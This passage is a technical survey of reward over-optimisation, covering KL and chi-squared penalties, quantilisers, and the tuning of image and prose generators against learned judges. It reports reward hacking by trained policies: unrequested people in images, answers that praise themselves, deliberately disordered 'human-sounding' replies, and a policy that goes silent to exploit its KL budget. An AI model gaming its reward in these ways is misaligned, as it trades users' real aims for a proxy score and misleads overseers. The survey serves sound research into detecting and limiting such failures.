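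They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normal, that is, light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed higher scores.

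The other condition, independence, probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a standard bell curve and the judge is correct on average at every level of quality. The judge makes no errors on very good or very bad work, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for anything within one standard deviation of the mean. Strict selection then picks mostly middling work that the judge has overrated, and the average quality of the winners never gets far beyond one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao's policies got worse although reward models seem to be light-tailed, though they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails.

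Heavy tails can also make a quantiliser useless. Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues covers random selection from all outputs above a score threshold, which is how a quantiliser selects. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. The 1/q limit on harm still holds, but the extra risk no longer improves average quality.

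Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if the reward treated all large losses alike.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence averages the increase in probability instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = (average of π(y)/π₀(y) over outputs y drawn from π) − 1

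Chi-squared divergence therefore penalises very large increases much more heavily. A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% has a chi-squared divergence of 99. The table shows the highest possible rate of harm when each limit is just loose enough to permit that quantiliser.

| Limit | One human story in 10,000 is harmful | One in 1,000,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No probability may rise more than 100-fold (quantiliser) | 1% | 0.01% |
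| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 10% | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 57% | 38% |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from this divergence. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

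true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The square root in the bound is the most that the error can add to the proxy gain. If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 4 and the proxy has risen by 1.8, the error accounts for at most 1.2, so the true reward has risen by at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75. Training may fail to find a policy with a positive bound, but developers can check the bound afterwards if they have a good estimate of ρ.

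Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings, including language-model training, where a large reward model supplied the gold score. In that setting, using a penalty mattered much more than which penalty was used. The starting model had a median gold score of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty but rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty.

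In tasks with many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more. A KL penalty usually compares the actions two policies choose in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the base policy stayed close to it by this measure, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalised differences in the situations the policies reached. With this penalty, the best true reward was −47.6 thousand, compared with −72.6 thousand for the base policy and −73.4 thousand for the ordinary KL penalty. In a pandemic simulation, however, KL applied to the situations reached gave the best result, ahead of chi-squared.

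A newer analysis by Sriraman and Block (2026), *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, favours something close to a quantiliser. It measures success by how often the chosen answer beats a fresh one from the starting model. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if n is well chosen and the judge usually ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly, but that too large an n still leads to reward hacking. They propose a version that penalises an answer only when its probability has risen by more than a factor of M. In its ideal form, this version samples from the top 1/M of the starting model's answers, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. They also prove that an earlier chi-squared version of best-of-n can do arbitrarily worse. However, their measure counts a disastrous answer as a single lost comparison, so it is a poor guide to rare,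 serious harm.

### When the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The 1/q bound covers costs that the proxy leaves out, but the proxy can leave out benefits too. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which method offers the best guarantee, depending on whether these missing costs and benefits are limited. If the benefits are limited, a quantiliser does. If the benefits are unlimited but the costs are limited, either pure imitation of people or pure optimisation offers a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. In that case, human work may be acceptable on average because rare, large benefits make up for its harms, and a quantiliser can discard the benefits while keeping the harms.

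Carey also trained quantilisers on human play in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the program scored points for making a one-legged robot lean forward, although the real aim was for it to hop forward without falling. The quantilisers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitation of the players only on the hopping task, using the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The quantilisers used trained networks to copy the selected play, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem describes.

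Repeated choices quickly weaken the bound. If a program picks each of two paragraphs from the top 1% of possible continuations, the whole text can become 10,000 times as likely, so a harm found in one in 10,000 human texts could appear every time. A quantiliser for stories should therefore rank whole stories. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between costs.

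### Base models that only imitate people

An editor with 50 human stories could pick one at random from the top 10%, but that would only reprint one of five existing stories. To get new ones, the editor needs a language model that imitates human writers, and the bound then applies to the model's rate of harm. If the model writes a harmful story once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10,000, up to one in ten of its top 1% of stories can be harmful. By the 3/n rule, the editor would have to read about 30,000 stories without finding a harmful one to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

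A KL penalty has the same weakness. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the person it copies, while the policy is infinitely far from the person. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it one time in 1,000. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

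Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the human data and favours the simpler ones. In a situation unlike any in the data, it cannot rule out that people would begin to behave in some simple new way. A policy can exploit this by waiting for such a situation and then pursuing near-maximal reward, while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. The size of that divergence depends mainly on how simple the reward and the new situation are to describe. More training data helps only by making simple new situations scarcer, which happens extremely slowly.

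Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of Mixtral wrote a student's lines, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The policy had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured from the original Mixtral. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to write nothing. The student's replies were then usually empty too, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5.

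Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once both sides had gone silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the policy still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the original model's teaching was preferred to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty lines, so a low average KL per token does not rule out this behaviour.

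The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple and easy for an imitator to continue, but Cohen and colleagues did not show that high-reward behaviour is simple in general. Mixtral is also far from the ideal imitator in the theorem.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the human does, so a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the human. When the plausible models assign different probabilities, the lowest ones add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such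 a model at a practical scale. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in the group might fail to account for the same possibility.

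## Image generators tuned to predictors of human ratings

Developers also use KL penalties when they tune image generators against a judge, which often predicts how much people would like a picture. One of the most widely used judges is the LAION aesthetic predictor, released in 2022 by LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. It influenced generators before anyone tuned them against it, because developers used it to choose training pictures.

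### The LAION aesthetic predictor

CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, turns each picture into 768 numbers, and the predictor computes a score from these numbers alone. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, trained the predictor on three collections in which people had rated images from 1 to 10.

| Collection | Size | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 176,000 ratings | Pictures that early image generators made from users' prompts |
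| LAION-Logos | 15,000 images | Logos |
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 250,000 photographs | Photographs from the website dpchallenge.com |

More complex networks predicted the ratings slightly better. Schuhmann still chose a linear model because, in his team's subjective view, its top-ranked images looked best. In IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, the predictor has five layers, but the nonlinear steps between them are switched off. A chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, so its roughly 930,000 weights reduce to a weighted sum:

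score = w · e + b

Here e is CLIP's list of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1, w is a list of 768 weights, and b is a constant. The formula does not include the prompt, so a generator optimised only for this score would produce the same picture for every prompt, the one with the largest value of w · e.

Schuhmann used the predictor to sort 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million scored at least 5, and the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, trained on those. 625,000, or one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5.

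In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that the ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. They also scored 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of 479 by Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. In LAION's dataset, images with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, and those with captions mentioning men were less likely.

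Among the Metropolitan Museum's images, European paintings had a median score of 5.73 and Greek and Roman art 4.29. This comparison is harder to interpret because, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, the predictor may favour flat, figurative art over photographs of objects.

The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that the predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. On the report's own set of human-rated images, the predictor's ranking correlated at only 0.29 with the human ranking. The report attributes the bias to training on pictures from AI art communities, but more than half of the training examples were photographs, so this may be only part of the explanation.

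### Judges trained on choices between images

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from people's choices between pictures generated from the same prompt. Each takes the prompt as well as the picture, so it can penalise a beautiful picture of the wrong subject. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers made these judges by adapting CLIP, or a similar network called BLIP, to predict a single score.

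Liu and colleagues tested these judges on four collections of human choices. On average, ImageReward matched the human choice 65% of the time, PickScore 69% and HPSv2 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv3, a newer judge built on a much larger vision-language model, reached 75%.

These judges also favour conventionally attractive pictures. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that image reward models penalise deliberately ugly pictures even when the user asked for them.

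### Scores alone or gradients through the judge

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. If x_t is the picture with t steps left, one step is

x_(t−1) = μ(x_t, t, prompt) + σ_t · ε

where the network computes μ, ε is fresh random noise and σ_t sets its strength. Each step is therefore a random choice, and reinforcement learning can treat the whole process as a policy that receives its reward when the picture is finished.

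Black, Janner and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with DDPO. The generator makes a batch of pictures and the judge scores them. At every step, training moves μ towards the noise drawn there if the picture scored above average, and away from it if the picture scored below average. DDPO needs only the score, so the judge can be any program that outputs one.

DRaFT, which Clark, Vicol and colleagues published the same year, also uses the judge's internal calculations. CLIP and the weighted sum are both differentiable, so DRaFT can pass the score's gradient back through the judge and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Going back through every step takes too much memory, so a common version, DRaFT-K, goes back through only the last K.

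A simplified calculation shows how much more information the gradient provides. Suppose the score is a straight-line function of d numbers, and a method without gradients estimates its slope from n random changes. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, is about

1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/n)

Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a picture compressed to 16,384 numbers. A direction estimated from 256 trials has a cosine of only 0.12 with the true gradient, and reaching 0.71 takes about 16,000 trials. Computing the gradient directly gives the exact direction from one picture.

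The gradient of a learned judge gives the exact direction in which to change an image to raise its score, even when the judge is mistaken. If a faint texture raises the score without pleasing anyone, random trials may take a long time to isolate its effect from other changes, whereas the gradient reveals it immediately. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradients of learned rewards as sharp and brittle, and says they often lead to severe over-optimisation. Withholding gradients only slows the search for exploits, since evolutionary algorithms have produced images that fool a classifier using only its confidence scores.

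### Lost content and lost variety

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of damage. In semantic collapse, the pictures lose recognisable content and no longer match their prompts. In diversity collapse, they become too alike. A generator that produces the same excellent picture every time someone asks for a cat has only diversity collapse.

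Kang and colleagues use three held-out judges that take the prompt into account, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, to detect semantic collapse. HPSv2 and PickScore are adapted versions of CLIP. The aesthetic predictor also relies on CLIP, so these two judges may miss some of the same faults.

Diversity is the average distance between pairs of pictures, measured in two ways. LPIPS compares how a trained vision network responds to the two pictures. DreamSim compares features from a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. Both distances are zero for identical pictures, but a high value does not guarantee useful variety, because unrelated or garbled pictures are also far apart.

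Lee, Kim and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the LAION predictor and measured both failures. DAS and DAV, in the last three rows, rely on search.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Variety (LPIPS) | Match to prompt (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS (search only) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV (search, then training) | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
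| DAV with a KL term | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DDPO and DRaFT raised the aesthetic score but reduced variety by more than a quarter. Their images also matched the prompt less well on average, although the results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT) that the size of the fall is uncertain. Lee, Kim and colleagues took the figures for both methods from the last version saved before they judged over-optimisation to have begun, so longer training would probably have done more damage.

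DDPO ended with a lower aesthetic score than DRaFT, even though it trained for up to 500 rounds and the other methods trained for 100. Kang and colleagues also found that DRaFT and ReFL, another gradient method, reached high aesthetic scores, which DDPO could not, but their images became much less varied and matched the prompt far less well. DDPO also lost variety quickly, so gradients are not the only cause of the loss of variety.

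The tuned generators' average scores are also far outside the usual range. Even Cortès's paintings have a median score of only 7.09, so the predictor's training data must have had few pictures that people rated 8.

### Unrequested people and a drift towards animation

In 2026, Liu and colleagues reported two specific exploits of a judge they had built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained the judge on about 800,000 human comparisons, then used it to tune the same generator by reinforcement learning. PickScore, which was not used in the training, served as the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later PickScore levelled off or fell, while the judge's score fluctuated or stopped rising.

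By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. Liu and colleagues noticed that the judge tended to score pictures with people higher. The generator had also shifted towards anime and illustration whenever the prompt did not ask for a realistic or photographic picture.

Both exploits are hard to detect by checking the picture against the prompt, because the generator can change whatever the user left unspecified without contradicting the request. A prompt for a mountain lake does not rule out a woman on the shore, and one that names no style does not rule out a cartoon. Liu and colleagues also found that the judge tended to prefer an attractive picture that departed slightly from the prompt to a plainer one that followed it exactly.

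Other judges lead to different exploits. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes pictures with exaggerated contrast and sharp but distorted features. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that generators tuned to human-preference judges settled on a few favoured styles, colours and layouts. It also reports on generators tuned to GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. These generators produced the correct objects, but the backgrounds were often simplified or missing.

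### KL terms and the choice of denoising steps

In a diffusion model, the KL penalty has a simple form. If the tuned and original generators add the same amount of noise at a step, the divergence for that step is

|μ − μ₀|² / (2σ_t²)

where μ₀ is the original network's output. The penalty adds this up over all the steps.

Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty mainly slowed the exploitation. Runs with and without the penalty produced pictures with similar faults once they had reached similar rewards. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings for language models, and Liu and colleagues also report that KL terms delay exploits.

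How a method uses the KL penalty still matters. Kang and colleagues compared methods that all included this penalty, limiting how often they could query the LAION predictor. SEIKO and Kang's own method, SQDF, trained a substitute judge on the scores they obtained and passed gradients back through it. The other method used reinforcement learning directly on the predictor's scores.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt (ImageReward) | Variety (DreamSim) |
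|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with KL | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's pictures matched their prompts much less closely and were less than half as varied. SQDF estimates the finished picture from each intermediate one and gives less weight to the early steps, when that estimate is poor. It also reuses good pictures from earlier in training. When Kang and colleagues weighted all the steps equally, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but variety and match to the prompt fell significantly.

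Yan and colleagues also blame the late steps. The picture has almost settled by then, and they argue that further training only overfits small details. Their method, AdaScope, starts training at the step where the picture's match to the prompt stabilises and stops where the reward levels off. They report a 66% improvement in performance over existing methods. They write in one place that the computation required fell by 59% and in another that it fell to 59%.

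The best denoising steps to train depend on the reward, because early steps largely determine what is in the picture and late ones refine its details. Training the early steps against a judge that ignores the prompt can change the picture's subject, while training the late steps can exaggerate texture. DRaFT-K trains only the last steps, so it is particularly prone to exaggerating texture.

### Several rewards at once

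An exploit that raises one judge's score may lower another's. Liang and colleagues therefore tuned generators to several rewards at once. When they added a human-preference judge to the GenEval reward, the images still contained the requested objects and had richer backgrounds.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 300 rounds of training. CLIP here measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and HPSv2.1 is a version of HPSv2. The middle row combines three separate runs, and the score in each column comes from the run trained on that column's reward.

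| Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| Each reward alone | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| All three together | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

Joint training kept most of the gain on GenEval but only about two-thirds of the gain on CLIP. The evidence that exploitation decreased comes from comparing the pictures, not from the scores, because all three scores were training targets.

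Liang and colleagues say that using several rewards delays exploitation and makes it milder. They recommend stopping training early because the generator can still come to rely on shortcuts if training runs long enough. Adding judges cannot remove a fault they all share, such as a preference for pictures with people in them.

### Search while the picture forms

Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and search for a good picture each time someone makes a request. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' version, the program compares several possible continuations at each denoising step by predicting the finished picture each would lead to and scoring it. It then favours the continuations with higher scores. The aim is to sample from the distribution that optimises the KL-penalised objective, rather than to find the single highest-scoring picture.

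In an experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues, an existing search method called DAS had the same average aesthetic score as DRaFT, 7.22. But the variety of its images stayed at the original 0.65, compared with 0.46 for DRaFT, and their match to the prompt was 1.07, compared with 0.19. The damage therefore depended on the method as well as the score. The researchers consider search impractical for many uses because it has to repeat its computation for every picture.

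The DAV method trains the generator to imitate the pictures that a search finds, then searches again from the improved generator. The training penalises the generator for giving a low probability to any of these pictures, which discourages it from concentrating on just one of them. DAV reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 without reducing the average match to the prompt, but variety still fell to 0.53. Adding a KL term recovered some of the variety but lowered the aesthetic score to 6.99.

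Searching again with the trained DAV generator raised the aesthetic score to 9.18, with an ImageReward of 0.91, so the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before tuning. The aesthetic score does not show that people would rate the pictures 9 out of 10, because it came from the LAION predictor, which was also the target of the search.

### Faster training without extra exploitation

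In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) redesigned four existing tuning methods to raise rewards faster, then checked whether the gains came from exploiting the judge more than the originals did. They found no sign of this.

The most detailed check used GenEval. Their redesign concentrated training on the first four denoising steps, which settle most of the layout, and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.97. (Liang's starting score was lower because that run didn't use classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence.) Scores rose on all six parts of the test, with final scores ranging from 0.87 for giving each object the right colour to 1.00 for drawing a single object.

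Two judges not used in training gave mixed results. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, rose from 0.289 to 0.316, while PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28. Lee, Chang and colleagues attribute the fall to GenEval, which gives higher scores to simple, unambiguous pictures that its object detector can recognise. In the other three settings, they found that their versions were no worse than the originals at balancing reward with variety, as measured by DreamSim.

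These checks show only that the new methods are no worse than the old ones, which may also exploit the judge. For GenEval, the researchers could not compare pictures side by side because nobody had kept the original method's trained generator. They say their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking. The breakdown by subtask would also miss the fault that Liang and colleagues found with the same test, because none of the six subtasks checks whether a picture has a background.

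## Judges of good and human-sounding prose

A judge of prose may have to learn from far fewer examples than an image judge, which can learn from hundreds of thousands of quick ratings. Prose takes longer to rate because it has to be read, and skilled readers are scarce. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained judges on professional writers' corrections to machine text.

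The dataset contained 1,282 paragraphs by language models, each paired with a trained writer's edited version. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, or roughly 10,000 in all, to remove faults such as clichés, ornate phrasing and needless explanation. Each pair implies a preference for the edited version, and each paragraph also has a quality score from 1 to 10. The edits show what a skilled reader would change, which is harder to learn from two independent drafts because they can differ in many ways and may both be bad.

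The best judge was a small language model trained on 1,000 of these pairs. It both chose the better paragraph of a pair and predicted each paragraph's score. To test it, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark. Experts supplied the preferences in four of them, and members of the public did so in the fifth, LM Arena. The last three columns show how often each judge agreed with the human choice.

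| Dataset | Texts compared | Judgements | GPT-4o | o3 | Best trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine | 1,120 | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and machine, or two machine | 144 | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| LAMP test | Human and machine, or two machine | 1,206 | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Two human | 300 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
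| LM Arena | Two machine | 1,959 | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | | 4,729 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

Two other general models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 51.7% and 46.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On Synthetic Mirror, however, GPT-4o chose the machine's text more than nine times out of ten, far more often than it would have by guessing.

The average gives every dataset equal weight, so Synthetic Mirror accounts for much of the trained judge's lead. Without it, the trained judge averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. Pangram, which detects machine-written text, also scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror but did little better than chance on pairs that did not compare human writing with machine writing. The trained judge had learned more than how to tell the two apart, because it scored 67.3% on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts. It did no better than chance at matching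 the public's choices in LM Arena.

### Choosing the best of twenty edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the judge to select among edited drafts. They trained language models to find and rewrite weak phrases, and generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. For each draft, three professional writers from a group of nine ranked three versions: the original, the edit the judge scored highest, and a random edit from those that scored at least as high as the original.

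The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, ahead of the random edit at 2.09 and the original at 2.26. The writers' preferences agreed with the judge's scores 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with the judge only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but agreement reached 80% when the gap was above three points.

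This selection was mild, because taking the best of 20 moves the output at most about 2 nats from what the editing model would write anyway, and nobody trained a generator against the judge. A three-point gap was a good sign among edits that the model produced without any pressure to score well, but it might mean much less if a policy had learned to raise its score by three points.

### Human-written, human-sounding and good

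The judge had been trained only on machine drafts and their repaired versions, so Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained it to recognise better writing. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that creative-writing students had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. The retrained judge gave language models median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 when they were given short prompts, and gave award-winning authors 8.9. With much more detailed prompts, the newest models scored about 7.0 and student writers 8.6.

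Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the models are far behind trained writers. That may be true, but the added scores depended on who wrote each paragraph and where it had appeared, and nobody marked the paragraphs individually. Since all 180 were written by humans and had high scores, the judge could have reached much the same ranking by learning to recognise human authorship.

Human-written, human-sounding and good are different properties of a text, though they are easy to confuse. A text is human-written if a person wrote it, human-sounding if a reader or judge takes it for human work, and good if it has what its readers value. For example, a person can write a dull story, and a machine can write a good one that nobody would mistake for a person's. A classifier that separates human from machine text therefore detects quality only if the two sets differ in quality.

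Even expert judges can prefer AI writing to human writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges chose the human text 82.7% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works, the experts chose the AI text 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred the AI writing under both conditions.

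Whether prose is judged good therefore depends on the reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with creative-writing degrees strongly preferred human excerpts to text from prompted models, while general readers rated the AI text higher for quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on quality was 0.41 among the trained readers but only 0.08 among general readers, so a single score per text would be a poor guide to what any one general reader liked. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines how beliefs about a text's origin bias both people's and models' judgements of its literary style.

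### Long answers that praise themselves

Reinforcement learning optimises against a writing judge harder than choosing among 20 edits does. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model, Qwen3-32B, against two kinds of judge, mainly on Chinese writing tasks. One was a scalar judge, which scores one answer at a time. They fitted it to about 200,000 preferences, 30,000 of them about writing.

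The policy trained on this judge wrote long answers and ended them with passages explaining how well the answers met the request. Some of its early answers were gibberish.

The other judge compares two answers to the same request. It writes out criteria suited to the request, criticises both answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10. During its own training, it earned a reward for scoring the preferred answer higher, and a smaller reward if the gap was less than two points. Jia and colleagues also corrected its tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. The policy then trained as follows:

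1. The policy writes a group of answers, for example 16, to one request.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares every answer with the reference. An answer that wins earns 1 and any other earns −1.
4. If the total is above 60% of the group size in either direction, the program discards the request, because the reference was probably unusually strong or weak.

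The reference comes from the current policy, so it improves as the policy does. The table compares the two judges and the policies trained on them. The in-house score, which serves as the gold score, comes from a separate judge fitted to human annotations.

| | Scalar judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on creative-writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Mean length of the policy's answers | 1,872 | 1,292 |
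| Mean length of self-justification | 417 | 58 |
| In-house score (1.23 before training) | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| WritingBench score (6.89 before training) | 8.87 | 8.29 |

If the answer lengths include the self-justification, it accounts for 359 of the 580 extra units of length, or about 62%. Length bias is known from other reward models, but here the policy also learned to add a specific kind of text, the self-justification.

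The comparison judge agreed with people less often than the scalar judge did on fixed pairs of texts, but the policy trained with it got the higher in-house score. On WritingBench, a public test, the scalar policy scored higher. Jia and colleagues attribute that result to reward hacking. If they are right, the same kind of writing inflated scores from both the training judge and the public test.

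The training algorithm changed along with the judge, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped more. Rewarding only wins may matter in itself, because an answer that narrowly beats the reference gets the same reward as one with an extreme score. Once an answer wins, adding more of a successful trick brings no further reward.

The human evidence is weaker. It comes from another pair of policies, both trained from a model already fine-tuned for writing. Across 166 cases, evaluators rated the policy trained on comparisons better in 28, worse in 18 and equal in 120. Chance could easily produce that difference. *UniCreative* (2026) also favours comparisons, arguing that they reduce the effect of a prompt's difficulty on the score. Its judge agreed with human preferences 80.7% of the time.

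### A reward for sounding human

Developers of companion chatbots may want replies that sound human even when nobody will mistake the chatbot for a person. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to train this quality directly by giving each reply a reward of 1 if a judge classed it as human and 0 otherwise.

The first judges were general language models prompted to look for coherence, authentic emotion and natural phrasing. The reward kept rising during training, but the replies became strange. One begins by dismissing secular morality, repeatedly tells the reader that they are free, loved and brave, calls them a hero and a light, and ends with "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classed this text as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation cited the repetition and broken sentences as signs of a person overcome by emotion.

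The judge had come to count a flaw that would make most readers suspicious as evidence of human authorship. Polished prose is a common sign of machine writing, so a judge can learn to treat disorder as a sign of a human author. The policy then earns a higher score by writing more disordered prose than people do.

Zhang and colleagues collected such outputs as a test and trained their own judges on human and machine conversation. The table gives each judge's accuracy on ordinary examples and on the collected exploits.

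| Judge | Ordinary examples | Collected exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that read only the reply failed in training, although it looks best. The policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that did not follow from the conversation. "Haha, no way" sounds human on its own, but a judge given only those words cannot detect the problem when the reply is to news of a death.

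The replacement judge read the whole conversation. Some of its training examples were human dialogues in which a machine had written the last reply. In others, Zhang and colleagues swapped the user's last message between two dialogues but kept the replies, so that a fluent reply no longer fitted what came before it. Of the two judges, they found only this one usable, although it misclassified more than two-thirds of the collected exploits. Those texts had exploited different judges, and accuracy on them poorly predicted which new judge would remain usable in training.

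The final model was trained with this reward and a second one for empathy. On a test of human-likeness in role play, the original model scored 2.85, the model after imitation training 3.08, and the final model 3.12. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating example conversations, before the human-likeness reward had any effect. In simulated emotional conversations, the final model succeeded in 14 of 30 and the original in none, but that result reflects both rewards.

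The work on empathy also helps to separate the effects of two features that *Writing-Zero* had combined. A scalar empathy judge picked the preferred reply in 98% of test pairs, yet the policy trained on it soon lengthened its replies to the maximum allowed. When Zhang and colleagues used the same judge to reward the policy for beating a fixed reference reply, this exploitation started after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Rewarding only wins, rather than the estimated probability of winning, also delayed the exploitation, but neither change prevented it.

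### What judges of creative writing respond to

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained judges only on stories by people, which avoided the difference between human and machine text. They took 43,827 pairs from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. The better story also had to be the later of the two, since an older story has had more time to collect votes.

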